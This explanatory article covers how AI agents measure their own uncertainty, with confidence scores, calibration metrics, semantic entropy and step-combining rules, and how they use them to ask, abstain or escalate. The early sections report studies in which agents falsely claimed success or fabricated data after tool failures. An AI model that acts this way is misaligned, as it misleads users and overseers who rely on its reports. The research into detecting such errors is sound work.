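# AI agents that measure their own uncertainty and ask, repair or escalate instead of guessing

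## How an agent acts on its own uncertainty

An AI agent is a language model (a program that generates text) that other software runs in a loop. On each turn, the model reads the task and the record of earlier turns, then writes its next action. The software carries out the action, such as querying a database, editing a file, sending a message or buying a ticket. It then adds the result to the record and starts the next turn. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or the software stops it. The full sequence of steps on one task is called the agent's trajectory.

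A mistake that would produce a wrong sentence in a chatbot can lead an agent to make a payment or delete a file. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines agent hallucinations as erroneous operations. These can begin when the agent interprets the goal, plans, calls a tool, reads the result or stores a memory, and they can pass from one stage to the next.

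Suppose a customer asks a travel agent program to "move my Friday flight to the morning". Her account holds two bookings for that Friday, one to Boston and one to Denver, both in the afternoon. The program could pick Boston, make the change and reply that her flight now leaves at 8:40. If she meant Denver, nothing in the reply would reveal the mistake. This is a silent error, which means a wrong answer or action delivered with no sign of doubt. A hallucination is a silent error in which the content is made up, as when the program confirms a change that it never made.

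Silent errors of the second kind can be common. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied runs from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks graded by the final contents of the database. One airline agent confirmed an updated reservation and a $686 refund, but the database had no record of either. Of the 393 failed airline runs, 45% ended with a false claim of success and 38% with an honest admission of failure; the rest were unclear. Across the whole benchmark, the share of failures that ended with a false claim of success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. The share was 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state of things independently. This suggests that independent checks may reduce false claims, though Advani studied only one domain that had them.

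Agents also fabricate when their tools break. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), between 6% and 26% of runs with a faulty tool ended in a confident fabrication. If the agent reports the missing data instead, somebody has a chance to fix the problem. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) gives a similar range, 10% to 25% of cases depending on the prompt, and finds that agents report the failure honestly when the tool's response declares it. Much of the fabrication came from asking a model to infer a failure that nothing in its input declared.

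### Why an early error spoils later steps

If the travel program wrongly chooses Boston at its first step, it will then search for morning flights there, compare fares and pay the change fee. The outcome will be wrong even if the program does each of these later steps correctly.

Errors would accumulate even if steps were independent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from the textbook case of an agent that gets each step right with independent probability p and never corrects itself. Such an agent completes t steps without error with probability p^t. At 95% accuracy per step, it completes a 20-step task about 36% of the time; at 99%, about 82%. The longest task it can finish with probability s has roughly ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a 50% chance of success, that is about 14 steps at 95% accuracy and 69 at 99%, so a small gain in accuracy per step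 lets the agent finish much longer tasks.

Real agents break both assumptions, with opposite effects. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of words and numbers and had them keep a running sum, a task that requires no planning. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, and it fell further when the researchers planted errors in earlier turns that appeared to be the model's own. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect of earlier errors. Agents also often recover from errors. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 runs of coding agents on command-line tasks and found that 71% of the successful runs had recovered from at least one error.

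Zhao and colleagues examined 1,184 failed runs from seven models of the 2025 generation, with a median length of 27 steps. In half of the runs, the agent had made the error that decided the outcome by step 7. Half were past recovery by about step 12, but visible signs of trouble typically appeared only around step 16. In one run, the command to enter a code repository failed without printing anything. The agent took the lack of output as success and built an entire website in the wrong folder. The first error message came at step 23, when it tried to save the work. The most common cause of a decisive error, at 31%, was a false assumption about the task or the environment that the agent never checked. Choosing Boston without asking is this kind of error.

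Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found the same early onset in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run. In 68 of those runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the end, but agents acted on it in only seven. A language model annotated the runs and the study reports no human check, so the exact proportions deserve some caution. The early onset is better supported because people settled every label in the coding study, which also found it.

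A confidence score on the final answer therefore comes too late for many of these runs, and the agent has to check its uncertainty while it works.

### From a score to an action

*From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a change in how uncertainty is used. Older methods rate an answer after the model has finished it, while newer ones use the rating during the run to control what happens next. The idea goes back to the reject option in pattern recognition. In 1970, C. K. Chow published a rule for when a classifier should decline to label a case. Spoken dialogue systems later used the same principle in their confirmation strategies. They accepted phrases that the recogniser scored highly, asked the caller to confirm doubtful ones, and asked for a repeat of those that scored poorly.

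Before an important step, an agent computes a confidence score, a number meant to rise with the chance of being right. It may get the score by asking the model for one, checking whether repeated answers agree, or using the probabilities the model assigns to its own words. It then compares the score with a threshold. Suppose the travel program requires 0.9 before it changes a paid booking. The request alone can't justify a score that high, so the program opens the customer's account to gather evidence and finds two bookings that fit equally well. The score for Boston should now be about 0.5, so the program should not act.

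The program could search for more information. If the airline had no morning flight to Denver, that would almost settle which city she meant. If both cities have one, the program should ask her whether she meant Boston or Denver. This is clarification, in which the agent asks the user a question before acting but keeps the task. She answers "Boston", the score rises above 0.9 and the program makes the change.

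If she reads the confirmation and replies that she meant the other trip, the steps she and the program take to notice and fix the misunderstanding are called repair. If she never answers the question, the program can abstain, which means leaving both bookings alone and telling her so. If the airline's records show two different change fees, or she wants the fee waived, the program can escalate by handing the decision to a member of staff.

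After each of these actions, the software has to recompute the score from what it has learned, a step that is easy to get wrong. In *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* (Sun, 2026), programs searched a directory of 200 people for one person, using a partial description. In the hardest version, visiting a wrong candidate also ruled out another, which cut the pool from five to three. A program that recalculated the pool found the right person in every run, while a model with the decision policy written into its prompt did so in 35% of runs. The model never received the updated count, so the comparison shows the value of the update more than any weakness in the model's judgement.

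The order of steps matters as much. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, describe a travel agent that is told to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Leading models cancelled the flight before discovering that no suitable seat existed, and then explained the problem to a customer who no longer had a flight. The benchmark does not count an apology after the cancellation as abstaining, which seems right. It consists of 263 pairs of tasks, and the tasks in each pair differ in one detail that makes acting right in one and wrong in the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that acts at random scores at most 25%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 17 models in the first half of 2026, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs.

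### Ambiguity and ignorance

A low score can come from ambiguity, which is uncertainty about what the user wants, or from ignorance, which is uncertainty about a fact or about how to do the task. The score alone is not enough to tell which. The travel program may be at 0.5 because it cannot tell which trip the customer means, and she can usually resolve that with a short answer. It may also be at 0.5 because it cannot tell whether her Boston ticket permits changes, in which case it needs evidence or a more able decision-maker.

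If the program mixes these up, it wastes effort and can do harm. The airline's fare database has no record of which trip she has in mind. She probably doesn't know the fare rules, and if the program asks her about them, it may get a confident wrong answer and act on it.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, also say that an agent should ask when a request is ambiguous, and retrieve information or defer when it lacks a fact. They connect this to an older statistical distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which is noise or ambiguity in the task itself, and epistemic uncertainty, which is the model's lack of knowledge. The older distinction fits a little awkwardly, because textbooks call aleatoric uncertainty irreducible, but one short question removes the doubt about Boston and Denver. Their survey adds sources of uncertainty that only agents face.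 For example, a seat map may be out of date, so the program should query it again, or the program may have read "Friday" as the wrong date three steps earlier, so it should go back and replan.

With a single uncertainty score, a program can detect that it should not go ahead, but it cannot determine whether to turn to the customer or the database. For that, it needs separate scores or a second check that identifies the source of the uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues place this kind of diagnosis between plain abstention and a learned policy for asking questions.

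### Signal, policy and execution

In most agent designs, a single call to the model assesses the situation, picks the action and writes the output. If the agent acts too early, the record of the run therefore gives little evidence of which step went wrong. Sun proposes splitting the work into a signal, a policy and execution. The signal is whatever quantity bears on the decision, such as a confidence score. The policy is an explicit rule that always maps the same signal to the same action. Execution is carrying out that action, which includes writing the question if the action is to ask.

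The simplest test of the design was a calendar assistant that needed four facts to book a meeting: date, start time, duration and attendees. A small model marked each fact as given or not given, and the score was the fraction given. After a failed booking, the assistant asked the user. Otherwise, it booked if the score was 1 and asked about all the missing facts in one question if the score was lower. For comparison, the same model chose between asking and booking in a single call, with the list of required facts in its prompt. Both versions always succeeded when the request was complete. The single-call version succeeded in 75% of runs with two facts missing, 60% with three missing and 10% with all four missing. The version that scored the request first succeeded in 100% of runs in all three cases.

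These large gaps come from a small experiment. All eight scenarios came from one imaginary meeting, each was run ten times, and the models were tiny by 2026 standards. The split version was also barred from blind retries and tended to bundle its questions, which may explain some of the gain. Sun expects stronger models to close part of the gap. The better argument for the design is that it helps diagnose failures, and for that the logged failures are more instructive than the success rates.

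One failure came from the uncertainty estimate itself. A user asked the assistant to schedule a meeting "with the usual team", and the estimator marked the attendees as given, so the assistant entered "the usual team" in the attendee field. No choice of threshold would fix this kind of error. The equivalent in the flight example would be a program that stopped reading the account after the first booking and gave Boston a score of 0.95.

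In a policy failure, the agent assesses its situation correctly but doesn't act on that assessment. In one retrieval task, a model read a few passages and chose whether to stop or fetch more. On questions where another search would have found the answer, the single-call version succeeded 12% to 14% of the time, compared with 86% to 88% for an explicit score with a fixed threshold (the paper's text and table differ by two points). In 64% of its failures, the single-call version correctly stated that the answer was absent from the passages but stopped anyway.

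Other studies also show a gap between detecting uncertainty and acting on it. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), a second model flagged suspect figures from faulty tools, but agents still reported the flagged figure in 77.4% of those runs. When the surrounding software withheld the figure, only 1.7% of answers were wrong, but this meant giving no figure at all. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models recognise ambiguity in requests but seldom ask about it.

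Execution can also fail when the score and the decision are both right. In another calendar run, only the duration was missing. The score was correct at 0.75 and the policy correctly chose to ask, but the assistant then asked about the date and time, which it already had. Sun changed only the prompt that wrote the questions, limiting it to the missing facts, and success in that scenario rose from 50% to 100%. Someone who saw only the failed bookings might well have adjusted the threshold instead.

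### Calibration and discrimination

The agent's later decisions depend on its confidence score, so the score needs its own tests. It should be tested for both calibration and discrimination, because it can have either without the other. Calibration is agreement between stated probability and observed success, so nine in ten of the cases scored 0.9 should turn out right. Discrimination is how well the score ranks right cases above wrong ones.

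Suppose a program handles twenty flight changes. It assigns a confidence of 0.9 to ten of them and 0.6 to the other ten, and gets six right in each group.

| Stated confidence | Tasks | Right | Success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It is the average gap between confidence and success rate across groups of cases with similar stated confidence, weighted by group size. Here the ECE is ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.0 = 0.15.

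The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right case has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. The program has 12 right cases and 8 wrong ones, which makes 96 pairs. The right case scores higher in 24 pairs, lower in 24, and ties in 48, so the AUROC is (24 + 24)/96 = 0.5. The program gives some changes higher confidence scores than others, but the scores are no better than chance at ranking right changes above wrong ones.

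The Brier score combines both properties. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Lower scores are better. Two other programs with the same 12 successes show how the three measures can give different results.

| Program | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| States 0.9 for ten tasks and 0.6 for ten, as above | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.285 |
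| States 0.6 for every task | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| States 0.99 for the 12 right and 0.95 for the 8 wrong | 0.39 | 1 | 0.36 |

The second program is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding when to ask, because every task gets the same number. The third is very overconfident about its mistakes and has the worst Brier score of the three, yet a threshold of 0.97 would catch every error. Finding that threshold requires past cases with known outcomes. No threshold can work without discrimination, but if the score is also calibrated, the designer can choose one in advance based on how serious each possible mistake would be.

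An agent can be well calibrated on each step and still misjudge the chance that the whole run succeeds. Lin, Lan and colleagues prove this with a coin-flip example. An agent takes two steps, each of which succeeds half the time, and states a confidence of 0.5 for each, which is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying the two gives a 0.25 chance that the whole run succeeds. But if both steps succeed when the same coin lands heads, the true chance is 0.5, and if one step needs heads and the other needs tails, it is 0.

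On a simulated household task, they found that steps tended to succeed or fail together, so multiplying the steps' success rates underestimated the reliability of whole runs. They therefore measure calibration against the outcome of the whole run, separately at successive checkpoints. Pooling the checkpoints into one figure hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the run.

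## Confidence scores and how they are computed

Tests of calibration and discrimination evaluate a confidence score that the agent already has. The agent's software can compute that score from five kinds of data, which differ mainly in how many extra model calls they need and how much of the model's workings the provider must expose.

| Score | What the software reads | Extra model calls | Access needed |
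|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probabilities of the words in the output | None | Output probabilities |
| Stated confidence | A number or phrase from the model | None, or one short call | Text only |
| Agreement among samples | Several answers to the same prompt | Often ten, plus comparisons | Text only |
| Internal-state classifier | Activity inside the model | Almost none after training | Hidden states |
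| Evidence signals | Search scores, dates, other sources | None, but searches cost time | The search system |

### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The software then picks one, either the most probable (greedy decoding) or a random draw weighted by the probabilities (sampling). Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole output:

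P(output | prompt) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Software usually works with −ln p, where p is a token's probability. This value is 0 when p is 1 and rises as p falls. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger et al., 2026) compares three scores built from these values: the sum, the average and the maximum. The sum is the negative logarithm of the whole output's probability. The average corrects for length, and e raised to the average is perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts a text. The maximum depends only on the least probable token.

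These scores can disagree widely about the same text. The table converts them back into probabilities for two outputs of 20 tokens each.

| Output | Product | Average (geometric mean) | Least probable token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 tokens at 1, one at 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 1.04 |
| All 20 tokens at 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.11 |

If the program is only 50% sure of the booking number in a flight change but sure of every other token, averaging the token probabilities can still give 97% confidence. Multiplying them has the opposite fault, because the many small choices of wording in ordinary prose make the product low even when the content is right. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) average over length for this reason in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, though they concede that the practice has "little theoretical justification".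 Retrieval systems use the least probable token while the model is still writing. In their survey of uncertainty in agents, Lin and colleagues describe FLARE, a 2023 method that drafts the next sentence and runs a search if any token in the draft falls below a set probability.

The probability of a sentence is the chance that the model would write exactly those words. Neither this number nor the others above is the probability that the output is true. Suppose a model always names Paris as the capital of France, but is equally likely to write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Each wording has a probability of one third, although the model never names another city. The model may also give a false sentence a probability near 1 if the misconception is common in the training text. Each token's probability also depends on the tokens before it. Once the travel program has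 written that the customer is flying to Boston, the Boston flight number can have a probability near 1, even if she meant Denver.

Token probabilities require no extra computation, but the designer needs access to them. Ye and colleagues note that they tend to be unavailable for the leading models.

### Stated confidence

A program can also ask the model how sure it is, in words or as a number from 0 to 1. Lin and colleagues trace this method to 2022, when researchers trained dialogue agents to hedge roughly as often as they were wrong, and fine-tuned other models to add a probability to each answer. The method is now common for agents built on closed models, because it needs only the model's text output and the agent can write the number in the same call as the action.

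A model generates its stated confidence as text, just as it generates the rest of its answer. According to the survey, models tend to give high, round figures, and the figure changes with the wording and format of the request. It can also shift towards what the user seems to want. A customer who writes "I'm sure you know which one I mean" may raise the figure without supplying any evidence. The survey connects this to a 2023 finding by Turpin and colleagues that a model's written reasoning can leave out the feature that decided its answer. A stated confidence comes from a similar process, so it may be right on average and still reveal little about a particular case.

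P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a confidence score taken from a token probability rather than from a number the model writes. The software gives the model a question and a proposed answer, prompts it to say whether the answer is true or false, and uses the probability of the token for "true" as the score. The simplest version takes one extra model call. The version that Farquhar and colleagues tested takes more computation because the prompt also includes a set of sampled answers and up to 20 solved examples. P(True) measures confidence in an answer's truth rather than its wording, but because the same model judges the answer, a false belief that produced the answer can also produce a high score. A higher score also doesn't always mean higher accuracy. In tests by Ye and colleagues, tool calls that scored near 0.5 were correct less often than those that scored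 near 0.2.

### Agreement among repeated samples

When a model has no firm basis for an answer, it often answers the same prompt differently when sampled again. Farquhar and colleagues call such answers confabulations, meaning they are both wrong and arbitrary, since irrelevant details such as the random seed can change them. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, one model sometimes named the correct protein variant and sometimes a neighbouring one.

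The simplest score is the share of samples that give the most common answer. This works for short answers that the software can match exactly. SelfCheckGPT (Manakul et al., 2023) extended the idea to free text. It samples more responses to the same prompt and checks how well they support each sentence of the original response. One version uses a language model to make the comparison.

A cheaper approach is to count words. *SelfCheck-Eval* pools the response with the samples and estimates the probability of each word as

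p(word) = (count + 1) / (total words + distinct words)

If ten pooled texts contain 100 words, 40 of them distinct, a word that occurs once in every text gets a probability of 11/140, or about 0.079, while a word that occurs only in the original response gets 2/140, or about 0.014. An invented flight number would get a low probability, but so would a correct but unusual synonym. *SelfCheck-Eval* therefore adds together the probabilities of words with nearly identical embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Word counts are still poor at distinguishing sentences that differ only by a "not".

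Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, compares whole meanings. Suppose the travel program needs the change fee for a ticket. It samples ten answers and puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other, which means that neither could be true without the other also being true. "$75" and "The fee is 75 dollars" go together because, given the question, they make the same claim. A small model trained to recognise entailment can do this, or a general language model. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, the semantic entropy is

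H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

Say six answers give $75, three say the change is free and one gives $150. Then

H = 0.6 × 0.511 + 0.3 × 1.204 + 0.1 × 2.303 ≈ 0.90

H is measured in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. With ten samples, its maximum is ln 10, or about 2.30, reached when every answer has a different meaning. *HalluScan* (2026) divides H by that maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, here 0.39. The score measures how much the answers vary in meaning, so 0.39 does not mean a 39% chance of error.

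If all ten answers give $75, there is one group with a share of 1, and H = −1 × ln 1 = 0. The result is the same whether the actual fee is $75 or $200. A model that learned an outdated fee and repeats it every time gets the best possible score, and more sampling won't reveal the error. The same happens if the model takes all ten answers from the same wrong page in the prompt. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not address errors that a model makes consistently.

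Entropy also measures how spread out the answers are, not how many samples support the one the agent uses. An even split between two answers has an entropy of 0.69, lower than the 0.90 above, even though each answer has only half the samples and the leading answer above had six in ten. When the program has to choose between two bookings, the share of samples that support its choice is probably more useful.

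Mistakes in grouping answers by meaning cause false alarms. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when a television service was launched, some sampled answers gave the year and others gave the full date in that year. The software put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer. Semantic entropy still had an average AUROC of 0.79 across five sets of questions and models of up to 70 billion parameters, compared with 0.69 for entropy over exact wordings. Those were question-answering models of the 2023 generation, but the comparison is good evidence for grouping by meaning.

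If output probabilities are available, the software can weight each group by the probabilities of its answers instead of by the number of answers. Farquhar and colleagues found that both methods perform about equally well, so it makes little difference if a closed model doesn't provide probabilities.

Long texts are harder to score, because two biographies of the same person may cover different facts without disagreeing. Farquhar and colleagues split a text into single claims, have a model write questions that each claim would answer, sample three new answers per question and average the entropies. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) skips the questions. It labels each of 25 resampled texts as supporting the claim, contradicting it or neutral, then computes the entropy of the labels. Used alone, this score has a serious flaw. The entropy is only 0.17 when 24 texts contradict a claim and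 one supports it, the same as when 24 support it and one contradicts it, so the software should also check which label is in the majority.

The other obstacle is the amount of computation, since ten samples at each of 20 steps means 200 extra generations, plus the comparisons. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reduces the computation by using a Bayesian method to estimate the distribution of meanings. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) replaces the entailment checks with embeddings from a multilingual model, which also makes the method usable across languages.

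*Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) combines several measures of agreement, since no single one works best everywhere. One is semantic entropy. Another treats the answers as points in a graph, with links weighted by similarity, and computes a continuous estimate of the number of groups. For each measure, the software compares the new prompt's uncertainty score with the scores of reference prompts that the model answers correctly. If exactly one of 99 reference prompts scores at least as high, the new prompt gets a p-value of (1 + 1)/(1 + 99) = 0.02. The software flags the prompt if any p-value falls below a limit adjusted for the number of measures. With enough reference prompts, this caps the rate of false alarms, but it does not guarantee that the system will catch any particular share of errors. Because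 all the measures use the same sampled answers, combining them does not help detect a false answer that every sample repeats.

### Classifiers that read internal states

While a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, known as a hidden state. A small classifier, often called a probe, can learn to predict from these numbers whether an answer is right. Farquhar and colleagues tested a simple one, a logistic regression on the final hidden state:

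confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the hidden state, and the weights w and the constant b come from training on questions with known answers. Once trained, the classifier adds almost no computation, so an agent can run it at every step. But it needs access to hidden states, which most closed models don't provide.

In the same tests, the classifier performed worse when it was trained on questions from a different dataset. This matters for agents because they keep meeting situations that nobody labelled in advance. Lin and colleagues found no study of whether a classifier trained on factual questions can judge actions in long runs with tools. Some researchers instead train on the agent's own decisions, and the survey lists one method that detects a wrong choice of tool before the call runs. The survey also cites evidence that probes can distinguish unanswerable questions from those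 a larger model could answer, which could help an agent decide whether to ask the user or look for better information.

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains the classifier on semantic entropy instead of correctness. According to *ShED-HD* (2025), such a probe reads the hidden states of a single answer and predicts whether the semantic entropy would be high or low, which avoids sampling at run time. It needs no answer key, since the training labels come from the model's own samples. However, a perfect probe of this kind would, like semantic entropy itself, rate a consistently repeated error as certain. A classifier trained on correctness could in principle catch that error if its training data included similar ones.

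### Evidence signals

All the scores so far come from the model. An agent that searches documents can also score what it found, but a search engine's ranking is a poor score by itself, because some result always ranks first. Singh and Pandey (2026) warn in *Beyond Top-K* that agents tend to treat the top result as the truth. Min-max scaling, a common way of scaling scores, makes this worse by giving the best result 1 and the worst 0, even if all of them are irrelevant.

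Another method, reciprocal rank fusion, merges two ranked lists by adding 1/(60 + rank) from each list for every document, ignoring the scores behind the ranks. In Singh and Pandey's example, the correct document comes fifth in a keyword search and first in a search by meaning, for a total of 0.0318. An outdated document comes first and third, for a total of 0.0323, so it ranks higher even though its similarity to the query is only 0.41, compared with 0.92 for the correct document.

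They propose a weighted sum instead:

confidence = 0.35 × top score + 0.25 × gap to the next result + 0.20 × coherence + 0.10 × freshness + 0.10 × authority

Coherence measures whether the top results point to the same answer, and authority separates official documents from sources such as forum posts. Suppose the travel program finds an old but official page of fare rules, with a top score of 1.0, a gap of 0.4, coherence of 0.9, freshness of 0.1 and authority of 0.9. Its confidence is 0.73. A page from this morning with freshness of 1.0 and otherwise identical scores would get 0.82. Age can therefore lower a document's confidence by at most 0.10, which seems too little, given that Singh and Pandey's motivating case is an engineer who caused a two-hour outage by following an outdated runbook. The scaling problem can also still distort the top score. A designer should fit the weights to past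 cases before relying on a score like 0.73.

Agreement between sources can be much stronger evidence, but only if the sources are independent. Suppose three websites each get yes-or-no questions about fares right 80% of the time, and both answers were equally likely beforehand. One site's "yes" makes the odds 4 to 1. Three independent yeses make them 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or about 98%. If all three sites copied the same press release, the odds are still 4 to 1. Lin and colleagues make the same point about groups of agents, which may share a base model or search system and so make the same errors.

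Disagreement between sources needs its own score. The survey reports that standard uncertainty measures may not rise when the retrieved evidence contradicts the model's answer. Conflicting evidence also requires a different response from missing evidence. If the program found no fare rules, it should search again, but if it found two conflicting sets, it should compare them or escalate.

### Scores for a tool call and its arguments

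An agent acts through function calls, which are short structured text that names a tool and fills in its arguments. For the flight change, the call might be change_flight(booking="BOS417", time="08:40"). Ye and colleagues adapted the scores above to such calls and tested them on eight open models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters. The product of token probabilities was slightly better than semantic entropy over ten samples at ranking correct calls above incorrect ones.

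Most tokens in a function call are nearly certain because the prompt lists the available tools and the syntax is fixed. Across the eight models, the average token probability was 0.97 for function calls, compared with 0.71 for a set of factual questions. The uncertainty is concentrated in a few tokens. In one wrong call, the model added an unrequested argument, the year 1882, and the token that introduced it was among the least certain in the output. Ten samples of that call would mostly be identical, so sampling would miss the uncertainty that the token's probability shows. With more randomness or 30 samples, semantic entropy, which relies on sampling, roughly caught up with token probability on requests that the tools could satisfy, but it needed many times the computation.

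Sampling also needs a different way to judge whether two tool calls are the same. Entailment models work on sentences, and in a trial on one model they grouped calls far worse than exact matching did. Ye and colleagues had more success by parsing each call and comparing the tool and its named arguments, ignoring argument order. This still can't settle every case because, as Lin and colleagues point out, two different database queries may return the same rows, and the same call may give different results an hour later.

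Some tokens in a call do not affect whether it is right. Suppose the model gives the booking number a probability of 0.55 and the style of quotation mark 0.6, with every other token at 1. The product is 0.33, although only the 0.55 could reflect the chance of choosing the right booking. Ye and colleagues therefore keep only tokens that affect the outcome: whether to call a tool at all, which tool, which arguments, their values, and how many calls and arguments there are. This hardly changed the ranking of calls, but it cut the calibration error of the product from 0.147 to 0.091. After the same filtering, using the probability of the least probable token gave a lower error of 0.053. The average was badly overconfident, as one would expect from the 20-token example.

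These results cover single calls by fairly small models. For a closed model that hides its probabilities, agreement among samples is still an option.

A tool call with the right arguments can still be a mistake if the agent did not need the tool. Lin and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which an agent's confidence that a call was warranted and its confidence in the final answer were miscalibrated in different directions, so the agent needs a separate score for each.

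Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, would divide each step further, with separate scores for the plan, the choice of tool and the arguments. In the flight example, that would locate the doubt in the booking number. The proposal then carries confidence forward from one step to the next:

c_t = δ × r_t + (1 − δ) × c_{t−1} × γ

Here r_t is the new step's score, c_{t−1} is the previous confidence, and δ sets how much the new step counts. The factor γ is the probability the model gave in advance to the kind of result the tool returned, such as success or an error. Suppose δ is 0.4 and both r_t and c_{t−1} are 0.9. If the model gave success a probability of 0.8 and the tool succeeds, the new confidence is 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.79. If the tool returns an error that the model gave a probability of 0.1, the new confidence is about 0.41.

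Using the tool's response makes sense because it is the only part of the step that the model did not write. But the formula also lowers confidence when tools succeed as expected. If every step scores 0.9 and every tool succeeds as expected with probability 0.8, the running confidence still falls to about 0.69. Mao's preliminary results come from reasoning problems, so nobody yet knows how much this matters in agent runs.

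### Combining the steps of a run

The agent needs one confidence score for the run so far to decide whether to continue. Suppose the travel program takes five steps. It reads the request (0.95), picks the booking (0.50), finds a morning flight (0.98), pays the fee (0.97) and confirms the change (0.99). The table compares four ways of combining step scores, applied to this run and to a run of 20 steps that each score 0.95.

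| Rule | Flight change | Twenty steps at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Minimum | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Last step | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Weighted average (0.6 for picking the booking, 0.1 for each other step) | 0.69 | 0.95 |

Using only the last step's confidence is the worst choice here, because the later steps all fit the chosen booking, whether or not it was the right one. Taking the lowest confidence across the steps shows which step is weak but ignores the run's length, so a run of 20 slightly risky steps looks as safe as a single such step.

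The product reflects both, but it can be too high or too low. Small overestimates build up over many steps. If each of 20 steps scores 0.97 but the true rate is 0.95, the product is 0.54 instead of 0.36. Dependence between steps can make the product too low, as in the household task that Lin and colleagues studied. In their experiments, overconfidence was the larger problem on short chains of questions, while dependence became substantial on the longer household runs.

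There is an exact version of the product. It multiplies the probability that each step is right given that all the earlier ones were right:

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1 right) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2 right) × …

Dependence between steps is not a problem here, because each factor already accounts for it. But the factors are hard to estimate, because this requires past runs in which every step was judged correct or incorrect, and fewer runs remain free of errors after each step. Like the textbook formula for independent steps, this calculation also leaves out recovery from errors.

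A designer can use weights to give more influence to steps where an error would do the most damage. The 0.6 in the table is arbitrary, but a program can learn such values. The survey describes SAUP, a 2025 method that adds up the uncertainties of the steps, using learned weights that depend on the situation at each step. Holistic Trajectory Calibration replaces the fixed rule with a simple model trained on features of the whole run, such as how the scores change over time. Both methods need past runs that resemble the new ones.

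With only one score for the whole run, the agent still has to work out where the error began. Donaldson and colleagues (2026) built a Bayesian network for agents that search before answering, which models how an error at one stage affects the next. According to Lin and colleagues, the network uses disagreement among samples and the model's ratings of its own work to estimate the probability of a fault at each stage and in the whole run. A similar network could trace the low score in the flight example to the choice of booking.

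## Whether confidence scores track errors

A threshold on a confidence score can catch an error only if the score is low when the agent is wrong. Most tests of this on whole runs use the confidence that the agent states. In these tests, agents overstate their chances of success, often by wide margins. The score may still rank successful runs above failed ones, depending on the task and on when the agent gives it.

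### Forecasts on coding tasks

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. In each task, an agent has to fix or extend real software, and it succeeds if its change passes the tests. Separate agents built on the same model estimated the chance of success. One saw only the task description and the existing code. A second read the record of the run at 25%, 50% and 75% completion. A third read the finished change, and a fourth did the same with instructions to look for bugs first. All four could read files but not run tests.

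| Model | Actual success | Estimate before | Estimate after | After, looking for bugs | AUROC (before, after, bugs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% | 0.62, 0.58, 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% | 0.53, 0.51, 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% | 0.64, 0.55, 0.64 |

Gemini's confidence estimate of 99% before starting leaves almost no room to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 0.7 or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful attempts were below 0.3.

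Reading the finished code did not improve the ranking. One task was to support a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. The agent that saw only the task estimated a 45% chance of success, because nobody could be sure of the setting's exact name without looking it up elsewhere. The agent that saw the patch found the logic sound and estimated 82%, but the patch failed. Each model had only 22 to 35 successes, so the difference between estimates made with and without the patch may be due to chance, but the overconfidence is far too large to be explained that way.

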